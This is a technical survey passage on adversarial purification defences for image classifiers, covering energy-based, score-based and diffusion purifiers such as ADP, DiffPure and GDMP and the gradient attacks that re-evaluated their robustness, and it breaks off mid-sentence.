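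Stronger poisons can also survive purification. When Narcissus altered 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, which is every image of one class, it succeeded 52% of the time after EBM purification and 6% after diffusion. When ε was also raised to 16/255, these rates rose to 78% and 69%. In both cases the classifier never sees a clean example of the class, so any remnant of the trigger is present in every image of that class.

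Combining the methods helped in some cases. Bhat and colleagues alternated short runs of the EBM and the diffusion model, which lowered the 52% to 4%. Because poisoned images had clearly higher energy than clean ones, they also tried purifying only the half of the dataset with the highest energies. Against Narcissus at ε = 16/255 with 1% of images poisoned, natural accuracy was 91% with this filter, compared with 86% when the EBM purified everything, and the poison succeeded slightly less often. Missing a poisoned image matters less here than in a detector at prediction time, because a few remaining poisons may be too weak to affect training.

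Bhat and colleagues also designed poisons to get past the purifier, by computing gradients through its Langevin chain. They reported almost no loss of protection. This is weak evidence if their energy network consists of flat pieces with sharp edges, like the one from 2020, because the gradient through such a chain is no better than BPDA's. Still, a poisoner has a harder task than someone attacking a finished classifier, because he has to finalize his changes before training starts.

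### A successor with one forward pass

*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025), written by the four people who wrote PureEBM and two others, replaces the chain with a single pass through a network. An encoder turns a CIFAR-10 image into an 8 × 8 grid of vectors, and the network replaces each one with the nearest of 512 standard vectors learned in training. A decoder then rebuilds the image from the standard vectors. A small change to a pixel often doesn't alter which standard vectors are chosen, and then it has no effect on the rebuilt image.

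Narcissus succeeded 1.6% of the time after this treatment, about the same as with the EBM, and natural accuracy was higher, at 94.6%. Branch and colleagues say the method is over 50 times faster than purifiers that need hundreds of steps. But they give no measured times, and their main network has 300 million weights, so one pass through it may take much longer than one Langevin step with a small energy model.

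They also report a surprisingly good reconstruction quality, which corresponds to a typical error of about 2.5 levels per pixel on the 0 to 255 scale. This is surprising because the network compresses each image from 3,072 bytes to 72, the size of 64 choices among 512 vectors. The network trains on the same images that it later purifies, so it may have partly memorised them. If so, it would reconstruct new images less well.

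Branch and colleagues also suggest purifying test images in the same way, which would add only one pass to each prediction. They measured poison success and natural accuracy, but not robustness to PGD. This method would be much easier for an adaptive attacker to attack than a Langevin chain. It has no noise to average over, and its only step without a useful gradient is the choice of the nearest vector, which BPDA can replace with the identity.

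## Purification in about ten steps with a learned score

A chain of 1,500 Langevin steps is too slow for most uses. Yoon and colleagues therefore built Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), which takes about ten steps. It adds strong random noise to an image and then removes the noise with a network that outputs the score directly, without computing an energy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, they reported a robust accuracy of 69.7%, compared with 54.9% for the 1,500-step purifier. A year later, another team attacked ADP with exact gradients through all its steps and measured a robust accuracy of 33.7%.

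### Learning the score by removing noise

An energy network gives the score only indirectly, through the slope of its energy. Yoon and colleagues point out that an accurate energy does not guarantee an accurate slope, and purification uses only the slope. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(1000x) to the toy energy x²/2 changes the energy by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by up to 1.

Score matching trains a network s(x) to output the score itself, one number per pixel value. The original version, from 2005, has a term that adds up how much each output changes with its own pixel. Computing this term exactly for one CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 backward passes, which is far too many for training. Denoising score matching avoids the term. The trainer takes an image x, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to make a noisy copy x̃, and minimises

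average of ‖x̃ + σ²s(x̃) − x‖² / (2σ⁴)

Here σ²s(x̃) is the network's correction to the noisy copy, and the loss is zero if the corrected copy equals the original. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.50, σ is 0.1 and the noise raises the pixel to 0.62. The perfect output is −12, because 0.62 − 0.01 × 12 = 0.50. If the network outputs −10, the corrected value is 0.52 and the loss is 0.02² / 0.0002 = 2.

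The network cannot recover every original, because different images can produce the same noisy copy. Its best output points towards the average of those images, and this output is exactly the score of the noisy images. When the noise is weak, this score is close to the score of the clean images.

Training the score network requires no sampling chains, because the loss uses only training images and random noise. Yoon and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with 300,000 updates and no sampling, whereas training the energy model for the 1,500-step purifier took 15 million Langevin steps.

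The purifier uses an existing network design that learns from many noise levels at once. For CIFAR-10 there were 232 levels, from 50 down to 0.0085 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The network's output points towards a cleaner image but has about the same length at every noise level, so the defender knows which way to move the image but not how far.

### From a noisy image to a label

ADP starts by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every pixel of the received image. This is eight times the largest change an attacker can make at ε = 8/255, and Yoon and colleagues argue that it screens out the attack. The noise also makes the image resemble the noisy copies the network was trained on. ADP adds this noise in one step, whereas a Langevin chain with τ = 0.01 would need 625 steps to add the same amount.

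The purifier then removes the noise with steps of the form

x' = x + α s(x)

where α is the step size. Unlike Langevin steps, these add no further noise. Nothing guarantees that they lead to a sample from the model's distribution, but Yoon and colleagues found that they raised the classifier's accuracy much faster than Langevin steps did.

The defender chooses α by testing how quickly the score changes. He moves the image a tiny distance δ along the score to a probe point x'', calls the network again and sets

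α = λδ / (1 − s(x)·s(x'') / ‖s(x)‖²)

with λ = 0.05 and δ = 0.00001. The rule assumes that the score near the image looks like that of a bell curve, and it aims to shorten the score by 5% at each step. On a number line, suppose s(x) = −x/0.25 and x = 0.5, so the score is −2. The probe point is 0.49998, where the score is −1.99992. The bracket is then 0.00004 and α is 0.0125, so the step moves x to 0.475, which is 5% of the way to zero.

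If real images followed this assumption, ten steps would leave 60% of the noise, and an ordinary classifier would perform poorly on the result. The real steps are probably larger, because the output stays about the same length while the noise disappears. It therefore changes less between the two points than the rule predicts, which makes α larger.

The defender repeats the procedure ten times with different noise, averages the classifier's probabilities and picks the class with the highest average. Robust accuracy improved as the number of runs increased to ten, then levelled off.

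### How much time ten steps save

Each prediction uses ten purification runs of ten steps each. Each step calls the score network twice, once for the direction and once for the step size, so a prediction takes 200 forward passes through the score network and ten through the classifier. If the runs are done in parallel, the latency is that of 20 sequential score passes and one classifier pass.

The older purifier needs 1,500 sequential steps, 150 times as many as ADP. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, so it makes 3,000 sequential passes compared with ADP's 20. If every pass took the same time, ADP would be 150 times as fast. But ADP's score network has 29.7 million weights, at least 42 times as many as the energy network. If the time per pass grew in proportion, ADP would be only about 3.5 times as fast. A graphics card can do much of a large network's work in parallel, so the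 real speedup probably lies between these two figures. ADP also averages ten runs instead of 150, which reduces total computation by a further factor of 15.

Yoon and colleagues gave no prediction times in seconds. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* reports that ADP takes 176 times as long to make a prediction as the classifier alone. This implies that each score pass takes about 0.83 times as long as a classifier pass, which is plausible because the score network has 0.81 times as many weights as the classifier. Running the ten repetitions in parallel would reduce the latency to about 18 classifier passes. If the classifier takes 5 milliseconds, the user would wait about 0.09 seconds with parallel runs and 0.88 seconds without them.

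### The robustness first reported

Yoon and colleagues tested ADP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in front of a classifier trained only on unaltered images. Most of their attacks were versions of BPDA. In the two joint attacks, the attacker also tries to make the purifier leave the image unchanged, either by lowering the score or by reducing the difference between the image and its purified version. SPSA is an attack that doesn't use gradients. It estimates which way to move the image by comparing the loss at many slightly altered copies, 1,280 in this test.

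| Attack | Noise of 0.25 | No added noise |
|---|---|---|
| None (natural accuracy) | 86.1% | 90.6% |
| BPDA, 40 steps | 70.0% | 76.9% |
| BPDA, 100 steps | 69.7% | not reported |
| Joint attack on the score | 70.6% | 80.8% |
| Joint attack on the whole purifier | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| SPSA | 80.8% | 47.6% |

With added noise, the BPDA and joint attacks averaged their gradients over 15 noise draws, which was slightly too few for the strongest attack. Robust accuracy fell from 76.5% with one draw per step to 70.0% with 15 and 67.6% with 50, and it was still falling.

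The right-hand column contains a clearer warning, because SPSA did far more damage than BPDA without using any information about the inside of the defence. This suggests that BPDA's gradient was poor. Yoon and colleagues saw noise as the remedy because SPSA failed once they added it. But noise also disrupts the attack, because if two copies of an image receive different noise, the difference in their losses may reflect the noise more than the change the attacker is testing.

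On CIFAR-100, ADP had 60.7% natural and 39.7% robust accuracy under BPDA, compared with 51.7% and 26.1% for the 1,500-step purifier. On simpler datasets, its accuracy was 96.4% for MNIST and 86.6% for FashionMNIST, but only under the easy attack on the classifier alone.

Yoon and colleagues also tested purification on images with ordinary damage such as blur, fog and camera noise. Average accuracy rose from 71.9% to 77.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from noisy images, where accuracy rose from 42% to 85%. On foggy images it fell from 88% to 63%. Classifiers trained on varied distortions averaged about 89% on the same images without purification.

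The ADP paper suggested adding less noise to images that look normal, to recover some natural accuracy. Attacked images usually had a longer score vector, so the defender would add noise of 0.25 to images whose score length was above a cut-off and 0.05 to the rest. Natural accuracy rose to 95.7%, and robust accuracy under BPDA stayed at 69.9%. However, the paper's joint attacks did not produce these longer scores. An attacked image below the cut-off receives only the weak noise, and with noise of 0.05, ADP classified just 6.1% of images correctly under BPDA.

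### Score models without added noise

In *EBM Life Cycle*, Hill and colleagues disputed the results obtained without added noise. They ran Langevin steps with a pretrained score model, starting directly from the natural or attacked image, and attacked the system with BPDA and EOT. They tested a range of chain lengths on 125 images and found no significant defence. The images quickly became oversaturated, and natural accuracy collapsed before the sampling could remove the attack. They blamed training by score matching, which never runs a chain and so gives the trainer no way to correct what happens along one.

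Hill and colleagues added noise at every step, while ADP's steps are deterministic. In the version of ADP without initial noise, Yoon and colleagues also tuned the step sizes by hand on a validation set. A few tuned steps could end before the drift begins, and the natural accuracy of 90.6% suggests that they did. Hill and colleagues' result therefore shows that a score model cannot simply replace an energy model in a long Langevin chain, but it does not refute ADP's figures.

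Those figures are doubtful for other reasons. Robust accuracy under BPDA was 76.9% without noise but 6.1% with noise of 0.05, and noise that weak should not remove almost all of a real defence. The different step sizes may explain some of the gap, and a failed attack probably explains much of the rest. Yoon and colleagues themselves describe the version without noise as vulnerable to an attack that estimates the gradient of the whole process. Both groups therefore had evidence that ADP needs its initial noise.

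### Randomised smoothing and what it guarantees

Adding noise before classification is also the basis of randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019 into a defence with a mathematical guarantee. The defender classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If the most common label has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, no change shorter than

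R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the answer. R is a Euclidean length, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 99% and p₂ = 1%, R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. The guarantee holds against every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet.

The guarantee of randomised smoothing holds because small changes to an image disappear in the noise. An image and its attacked version each produce a distribution of noisy copies, and if the two distributions overlap enough, no classifier can treat them very differently. The guarantee also holds if a purifier cleans each copy before classification, so ADP is a form of randomised smoothing.

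Hill and colleagues wrote that standard randomised smoothing sets an upper limit on the robustness of a defence that adds noise and then removes it with a score model. They were describing a similar method by Lee and Oh, not ADP, and gave no proof. The claim is correct for the guarantee, because a better purifier can raise p₁ but the guaranteed length still comes from the same formula. The purifier also cannot restore details that the noise has destroyed.

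The claim does not hold for robust accuracy measured with real attacks. The formula allows for the worst possible arrangement of the classifier's mistakes, and a real classifier may withstand much larger changes. ADP does not always do worse than earlier smoothed classifiers either. At σ = 0.25 it labelled 86% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 75% for the original smoothed classifier and 77% for a later one. At σ = 0.5 it labelled 62% correctly, below their 65% and 68%.

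The guarantee is nonetheless too weak for the main test. If an attacker changes all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255, the Euclidean length of the change is 1.74, three times the guaranteed length of R = 0.58 in the example. That length covers every attack only up to about ε = 2.7/255. Covering 8/255 with the same noise would require the classifier to mislabel fewer than two noisy copies in a trillion. ADP's noise therefore does not mask an attack of this size, even though the noise is much larger at each pixel, because the attacker coordinates the changes across pixels.

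A guarantee also takes more computation than an ordinary prediction, because the defender needs many copies to estimate p₁ precisely. Even if 100 copies all receive the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p₁ is above 93%, which gives a length of about 0.38. With ADP's usual ten runs, the length would be almost zero. Yoon and colleagues used 100 copies for each of 100 images and called their results approximate. They reported stronger guarantees than the original smoothing method at σ = 0.12 and comparable ones at σ = 0.25.

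### The re-test with exact gradients

Yoon and colleagues listed an attack that uses the exact gradient of the whole purifier but reported no result for it. Francesco Croce, who had helped build AutoAttack, and his colleagues reported one in 2022 in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. They pointed out that BPDA was unnecessary because ADP consists only of network passes, which standard software can differentiate.

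Croce's group ran ten steps of APGD and averaged exact gradients over 200 noise draws at each step. For simplicity, they left the step-size calculation out of the gradient, since including it did not help. On 1,000 images, ADP had 86.9% natural accuracy and 33.7% robust accuracy. Lee and Kim later found a similar robust accuracy, 33.5%, in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*.

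The new attack used 2,000 purification runs per image (ten steps with 200 draws each), while the original BPDA attack used 1,500 (100 steps with 15 draws each). Since the attacks were similar in size, most of the extra damage came from the better gradient, as it did in the exact attack on the 1,500-step purifier.

The group re-tested nine defences that run an optimisation or other iterative procedure at prediction time. The table below lists times as multiples of the classifier's prediction time alone, and its last three columns give accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Tests use ε = 8/255 unless the table gives another value.

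| What the defence does | Time | Weaker attack | Re-test | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes two altered copies of the image agree | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Matches features of altered copies and separates other images | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Adds noise and removes it (ADP) | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Corrects the classifier's internal values (ε = 2/255) | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
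| Raises the loss for all classes | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Lowers an attack detector's score | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Raises confidence in the first prediction | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Takes one step towards images a second network accepts as clean | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Solves a differential equation in one layer | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |

Slower defences did not reliably add more robustness. The slowest gained under four percentage points, and none of the five that started with an adversarially trained classifier made it more robust. ADP had by far the largest gain, 33.7 points over a classifier with no robustness. But the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack with a single forward pass.

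### Why a cheap chain is easy to differentiate

An exact gradient normally needs memory that grows with the length of the chain, which limited Du and colleagues to about 150 steps of the small energy model before they used checkpointing. Larger networks need more memory per step, and Lee and Kim reached the limit of a 40-gigabyte card after 20 steps of a diffusion model. ADP takes only ten steps, so the attacker can store the whole calculation.

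ADP also removes two other obstacles. All its randomness comes from the initial noise, so once the attacker has drawn that noise, the rest of the run is deterministic. And because the network outputs the score directly, the gradient through one step (with the step size held fixed) is

∂x'/∂x = I + α ∂s/∂x

which needs only first derivatives of the network, not the second derivatives that a Langevin step on an energy network requires. The gradient through a whole ADP run is a product of only ten such factors, so it is less likely to vanish or explode than a product of 1,500.

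Speeding up purification therefore speeds up the attack too. An exact gradient through one run takes a few times as long as the run itself, so making the run ten times faster does the same for the gradient. The 2,000 runs in the re-test amount to 200 ordinary predictions plus the backward passes. If one prediction took a second of GPU time, the attack would take roughly five to ten minutes per image. Croce's group suggested that slow defences might still be worthwhile if each extra second of computation for the defender added more than a second for the attacker. ADP does increase the attacker's work, but 2,000 runs are still feasible.

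A longer chain only delays this attack. When the attacker used exact gradients through all 1,500 steps, the smooth version of the long-chain purifier kept 6.1% robust accuracy, compared with ADP's 33.7%. The two tests used different images and attack settings, but the gap is large. ADP's stronger initial noise may explain part of the gap, because a Langevin chain adds its noise gradually and the energy gradient starts pulling the image back after the first step.

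## Diffusion purifiers and their distillation to a single step

ADP has to estimate the size of every step because its network is not given the amount of noise left in an image. Diffusion models avoid this problem because their networks take the noise level as an input. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used such a model to build a purifier called DiffPure. The paper reported a robust accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, higher than the adversarially trained classifiers in its comparison, but purifying one image took about ten seconds. Later attacks with better gradients reduced the robust accuracy to 47% and then to 39%. Another group has since cut purification to one pass through the diffusion network, which takes about 0.1 seconds, but has tested it only against fairly weak attacks.

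### Scores at many noise levels

A diffusion model has a forward process that gradually turns an image into noise and a reverse process that turns noise back into an image. Time t runs from 0, an ordinary image, to 1, pure noise. The noisy image at any time has a simple formula:

x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · z

Here z is Gaussian noise and α(t) falls from 1 to almost 0. At t = 0.1, α is about 0.90, so the image keeps 95% of its strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values from −1 to 1, so the noise is about 0.17 on the 0 to 1 scale. That is five times the largest change an attacker can make at ε = 8/255 and about two thirds of ADP's noise.

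Like ADP's network, s(x, t) learns by denoising score matching. It is trained over all noise levels from 0 to 1 and gives a separate score for each. The score captures fine detail at low noise levels but only the rough layout of an image at high ones.

An energy model could in principle supply the same scores. The noisy images at time t have a probability density, so they have an energy E_t, and the true score is −∇E_t. But the network outputs one number per pixel value, and these numbers need not be the slope of any single energy. For an image with two pixels, a and b, the output (b, −a) would move the image in a circle. No energy can produce this motion, because it would have to fall all the way round the circle and still return to its starting value. A diffusion purifier therefore usually has no energy to use for detecting attacks, but each step needs only a forward pass through the network.

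### How DiffPure cleans an image

DiffPure adds noise to the received image up to a chosen time t* and then runs the reverse process back to 0. One reverse step is

x' = x + b · (x/2 + s(x, t)) + √b · z

where b is the amount of noise variance the step handles. It falls from about 0.002 at t = 0.1 to 0.0001 near t = 0. This is close to a Langevin step with τ² = b, except that the score has twice the weight and the x/2 term undoes the shrinking from the forward process. The score also changes at every step to match the remaining noise, whereas a Langevin purifier uses the same energy throughout. With 1,000 steps for the full range of t, t* = 0.1 takes 100 steps.

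Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as noise increases. This does not guarantee that any particular image is safe, and too much noise also destroys the content that the classifier needs. A formula from their appendix shows both effects. If real images vary along some direction with variance σ², and the model is perfect, the share of a change along that direction that survives purification is on average

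σ²α / (1 − α + σ²α)

At t* = 0.1, purification keeps 90% of the change along a direction in which real images vary a lot (σ² = 1), such as overall brightness, but only 8% along a direction with σ² = 0.01, such as fine speckle. At t* = 0.3, these shares fall to about 40% and 1%, so purification removes more of the attack but also more of the picture.

The formula assumes Gaussian data, but it suggests that an attack on a diffusion purifier should change the image in ways that real images also vary. The exact gradient is weighted towards such changes, but BPDA's approximation of it is not.

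### The first results and the time per image

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, DiffPure with t* = 0.1 had 89.0% natural accuracy and 70.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same design had 65.2% robust accuracy. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 classifier and t* = 0.15 had 67.8% natural accuracy and 40.9% robust accuracy, compared with 37.9% robust accuracy for the best adversarial training. Each robustness test used 512 images.

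The results on unfamiliar attacks looked even better. With t* = 0.125, DiffPure kept 70.0% accuracy under per-pixel changes, 70.9% under changes of Euclidean length 1, and 55.0% under StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. A classifier trained against per-pixel attacks kept 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8% on the same three attacks.

The table gives the time for one image in seconds, measured by Nie and colleagues on an NVIDIA V100, a data-centre graphics card.

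| Dataset | No purification | t* = 0.05 | t* = 0.1 | t* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.055 | 5.12 | 10.56 | 15.36 |
| ImageNet | 0.062 | 5.58 | 11.13 | 17.14 |

DiffPure uses 100 reverse steps where the energy-based purifier uses 1,500, but the delay is hardly shorter because each reverse step took about 0.1 seconds. One DiffPure run on one image took 10.6 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for a batch of 100 energy-based chains on a different card.

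ImageNet images took almost the same time as CIFAR-10 images despite having far more pixels. This suggests most of the time went to starting the network's many operations one after another, not to the arithmetic. If so, larger batches would raise throughput considerably without shortening the time needed for any single image. Nie and colleagues said DiffPure was too slow for real-time use.

They also compared three ways of cleaning an image with the same trained network:

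| Method | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Langevin steps with a fixed score | 87.4% | 38.5% |
| Reverse process without fresh noise | 90.8% | 39.9% |
| Reverse process with fresh noise | 89.0% | 70.6% |

The Langevin version treats the score at t = 0 as the slope of a fixed energy, as in the older purifiers. Nie and colleagues think it does worse because that score is reliable only near clean images, while the reverse process uses scores learned from noisy ones. They say fresh noise helps so much because it makes the defence harder to attack, but the noise may only have made their particular attack fail.

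### The memory problem and a better gradient

An exact attack on DiffPure has to differentiate through 100 or more passes of a large network, but a 40-gigabyte GPU has enough memory for only about 20.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which stores almost nothing. It works backwards from the purified image, reconstructing the intermediate images and computing the gradient. The reconstruction is exact only for infinitely small steps. When they tested the method on one-dimensional bell curves, the error shrank with the step size. But a deep network is far less smooth than a bell curve, so small errors in the reconstructed images could make the gradient inaccurate.

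*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, by Lee and Kim, gives a simpler way to compute the attack gradient. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in a few large steps or many small ones, so the attacker replaces the 100-step purifier with a surrogate that takes, for example, five steps, and differentiates directly through it. The attacker then tests the finished image on the real purifier. The gradient is accurate for the surrogate, which differs slightly from the real purifier.

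They combined this gradient with 200 steps of PGD, averaging over 20 noise draws at each step. The results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 were much lower than under BPDA:

| Purifier | BPDA | PGD with direct or surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |

With the adjoint method, the same PGD attack had left DiffPure at 74.4%, so the better gradient accounts for a drop of 28 points. AutoAttack was weaker than PGD and left DiffPure at 63.6%, probably because it reduces its step size when the loss stops rising, which can happen by chance in a randomised defence.

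*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why BPDA fails against diffusion purifiers. The identity function approximates blurring and JPEG compression well because they barely alter an image, but it approximates diffusion purifiers poorly because they noticeably change the structure of even clean images. The paper's measurements also suggest that purifiers rarely restore the original image, and more often weaken the attacker's change or alter its direction.

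The better gradient also removed most of the apparent benefit of fresh noise. In tests with five reverse steps, robust accuracy at t* = 0.1 was 44.8% with fresh noise and 37.2% without it. At t* = 0.2, the figures were 50.4% and 51.3%. So most of the 31-point gap in the original comparison probably came from a weak attack on the noisier version.

Lee and Kim's evaluation of DiffPure agreed more closely with the original for small Euclidean perturbations. At a length of 0.5, they found a robust accuracy of 79.5%, and Nie and colleagues had reported 78.6%. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same design kept 85.1% under PGD, so DiffPure was less robust on this measure too.

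### When guidance protects the attack

GDMP, another diffusion purifier from 2022, adds guidance to keep the purified image close to the received one. At each reverse step, it computes a distance between the two images and adjusts the image being cleaned slightly to reduce that distance. It can also repeat the cycle of adding and removing noise.

GDMP guides purification with the received image, which is a problem because that image contains the attack. Lee and Kim tested GDMP without guidance and with guidance that measured distance by either the mean squared difference between pixels or SSIM, which compares local structure.

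| Guidance | Natural accuracy | BPDA | Surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Mean squared difference | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| SSIM | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Guidance improved accuracy on unaltered images and did not seem to reduce robustness when tested with BPDA. Attacks with better gradients showed that the most accurate version had almost no robustness. An attacker can use the guidance to make an adversarial change survive purification, and BPDA's gradient leaves out this effect of the guidance.

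### More rounds for more robustness

Lee and Kim then looked for better settings and found that robust accuracy rose with the amount of noise up to t* = 0.2 and fell beyond it, while natural accuracy fell throughout. Averaging the classifier's outputs over several runs mainly helped on unaltered images. With 40 runs at t* = 0.2, natural accuracy rose by eight points and robust accuracy stayed about the same.

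Their recommended schedule purifies a CIFAR-10 image eight times in a row. Four rounds use 30 noise steps each, two use 50 and two use 125, and each round has as many reverse steps as noise steps. Starting with little noise worked better than using the same amount in every round. The final prediction averages ten complete runs.

This schedule reached 90.2% natural accuracy and 55.8% robust accuracy, the latter nine points higher than DiffPure's. Adversarial training with the same classifier design reached 66.0% robust accuracy under PGD and 63.4% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, the schedule had higher robust accuracy than adversarial training (42.2% compared with 39.1%), but the attack used 20 PGD steps instead of 200.

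The eight rounds take 470 reverse steps, so at DiffPure's speed one prediction would take about 50 seconds, even with all ten runs in parallel. The nine extra points may also partly reflect a weaker attack, because its surrogate had to approximate 470 steps, and longer processes are harder to approximate.

Adding a purifier to an adversarially trained classifier can reduce its robustness. Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination improved robustness, but when Lee and Kim attacked using direct gradients, the strongest classifier in their test kept 69.0% accuracy alone, 58.2% behind a purifier with t* = 0.1, and 53.0% with t* = 0.2. The purifier probably removes details the classifier relies on and gives the attacker a second network to manipulate.

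### Exact gradients and repeated attempts

Gradient checkpointing solves the memory problem here too, as it did for the 1,500-step purifier. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found errors in earlier implementations of it for diffusion purifiers. Rounding probably caused some to recompute each step at a slightly wrong time. None included the gradient through the guidance, which needs second derivatives that standard software leaves out by default.

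An earlier result suggested that the gradients used to attack DiffPure were wrong. In *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), an attack meant to use exact gradients left DiffPure with 36.9% accuracy. Under the same kind of measure, BPDA left it with 32.8% in tests by Kassis and colleagues, although BPDA only approximates the purifier's gradient with the identity. An attack with exact gradients should have reduced accuracy at least as much. With corrected gradients, accuracy fell to 17.2%.

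That measure is much stricter than those in earlier tests. It runs the purifier ten times at each attack step and counts the attack as successful if any run gives the wrong label. Wang and colleagues justify this by noting that an attacker can often resubmit the same image. A spammer, for instance, needs only one message to get through.

A defender can respond by running the purifier ten times and taking the most common label. Suppose 20% of runs mislabel an image. At least one of ten runs is then wrong 89% of the time, but six or more are wrong only 0.6% of the time. Kassis and colleagues tested this majority vote as well. DiffPure's results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 now range widely:

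| Test of DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA, Nie and colleagues | 81.4% |
| AutoAttack with the adjoint method, Nie and colleagues | 70.6% |
| PGD with surrogate gradients, Lee and Kim | 46.8% |
| AutoAttack with exact gradients, majority of ten runs, Kassis and colleagues | 39.5% |
| AutoAttack with exact gradients, any of ten runs wrong, Kassis and colleagues | 17.2% |

The last two rows use a larger classifier, for which Lee and Kim had measured 51.1%. Kassis and colleagues also judged each attack by a single run, as was the older practice, and found 48.1%. The drop to 17% therefore comes largely from stricter counting, and 39.5% is the better estimate for a defender who has the compute for ten runs.

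Even that figure may be slightly too low. The attack stops as soon as the majority is wrong, so a chance error at any of up to 100 steps counts as a success. A 0.6% chance of such an error per step would add up to about 45% over 100 steps. A fresh set of ten runs might label some of these images correctly, though an attacker who can resubmit images would benefit from chance in the same way. The test also used only 256 images, which gives a standard error of three points.

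GDMP's robust accuracy was 16.8% under the majority vote. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, DiffPure's was 30% to 33%, compared with the 43% to 44% that Nie and colleagues reported for the same two classifiers.

Attacks designed for diffusion purifiers did little better than ordinary ones once the gradients were correct. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributed the failure of ordinary attacks to memory limits, randomness and vanishing or exploding gradients, and added an extra loss at each reverse step. Against DiffPure with a majority vote, it did exactly as well as the plain attack. *DiffHammer*, which concentrates on the purification runs that look easiest to fool, beat the plain attack by three images out of 256.

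Kassis and colleagues also offer a proof that an attack through the purifier manipulates the score network itself, so the purifier does not always return an image to the distribution of real data. The proof does not determine how far accuracy must fall, which has to be measured.

Their most striking correction concerns MimicDiffusion, which generates its output from pure noise and uses the received image only as guidance. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 92.7%. Because the received image affects the output only through the guidance, an attack that omits the guidance gradient has almost no gradient to use. With that gradient included, robust accuracy was 25.8% under a majority vote and 2.7% when a single wrong run counted as a successful attack.

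### Changes that look natural

Kassis and colleagues then dropped the limit on how much each pixel could change. Their low-frequency attack replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, so neighbouring pixels change together. The attack optimises the weights and also changes pixels directly before this smoothing. It uses LPIPS, a network trained to measure visual similarity, to keep the result looking like the original.

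This attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with a majority vote. The CIFAR-10 vote used 128 runs, so chance explains little of the result. When an adversarially trained classifier was placed behind DiffPure, accuracy was still only 0.8%.

These figures are not comparable with those at ε = 8/255, because the attacker may change some pixels by more than that. But they undermine the claim that diffusion purifiers protect against every kind of attack. They also fit the formula for the changes that survive, since real images vary much more in smooth patches of light and colour than in fine speckle.

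*TARO* (2026) introduces a purifier that runs an optimisation with a diffusion model, and reports that it stays substantially more robust under the low-frequency attack. In the same test, DiffPure with a newer diffusion model and a purifier with a single denoising step both fell to 0.0%. The test used only 64 images, repeated three times, because averaging over 20 noise draws at each of 100 attack steps required so much computation.

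Attacks on diffusion purifiers are commonly tested on small sets of images. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes one that took two A100 graphics cards two days to run on 64 images, or 16 images per card per day. At that rate, one card would take 625 days to run the attack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

### Fewer reverse steps

The simplest way to make a diffusion purifier faster is to take larger steps. *Purify++* (2023) was an early attempt to simulate the diffusion process more efficiently. It also used a better diffusion model and controlled the randomness more tightly.

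Larger steps are possible because the network can estimate the clean image directly from a noisy one. If ẑ is its estimate of the noise, the estimated image is

x̂ = (x(t) − √(1 − α) · ẑ) / √α

Suppose α = 0.9, a pixel has the value 0.5 and the noise z is 1. The noisy pixel is 0.791. If the network estimates the noise as 0.9, the estimate of the clean pixel is 0.533. The purifier can then add back less noise and estimate again, skipping the noise levels in between.

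Lee and Kim's tests show that cutting the reverse process to five steps reduces robustness only slightly. At t* = 0.1, robust accuracy was 44.8% with five steps, compared with 46.8% for the full DiffPure. At 0.1 seconds per step, the delay on a V100 would fall from about ten seconds to half a second. The five-step figure is also more reliable, because the attacker could differentiate through all five steps directly. More steps did improve robustness somewhat in their tests, especially with fresh noise at each step.

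Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, tried to get more from a small number of steps by adding more randomness. After each estimate of the clean image, ordinary sampling reuses part of the old noise. Their method, DiffAP, throws all of it away and adds completely new noise at the next lower level:

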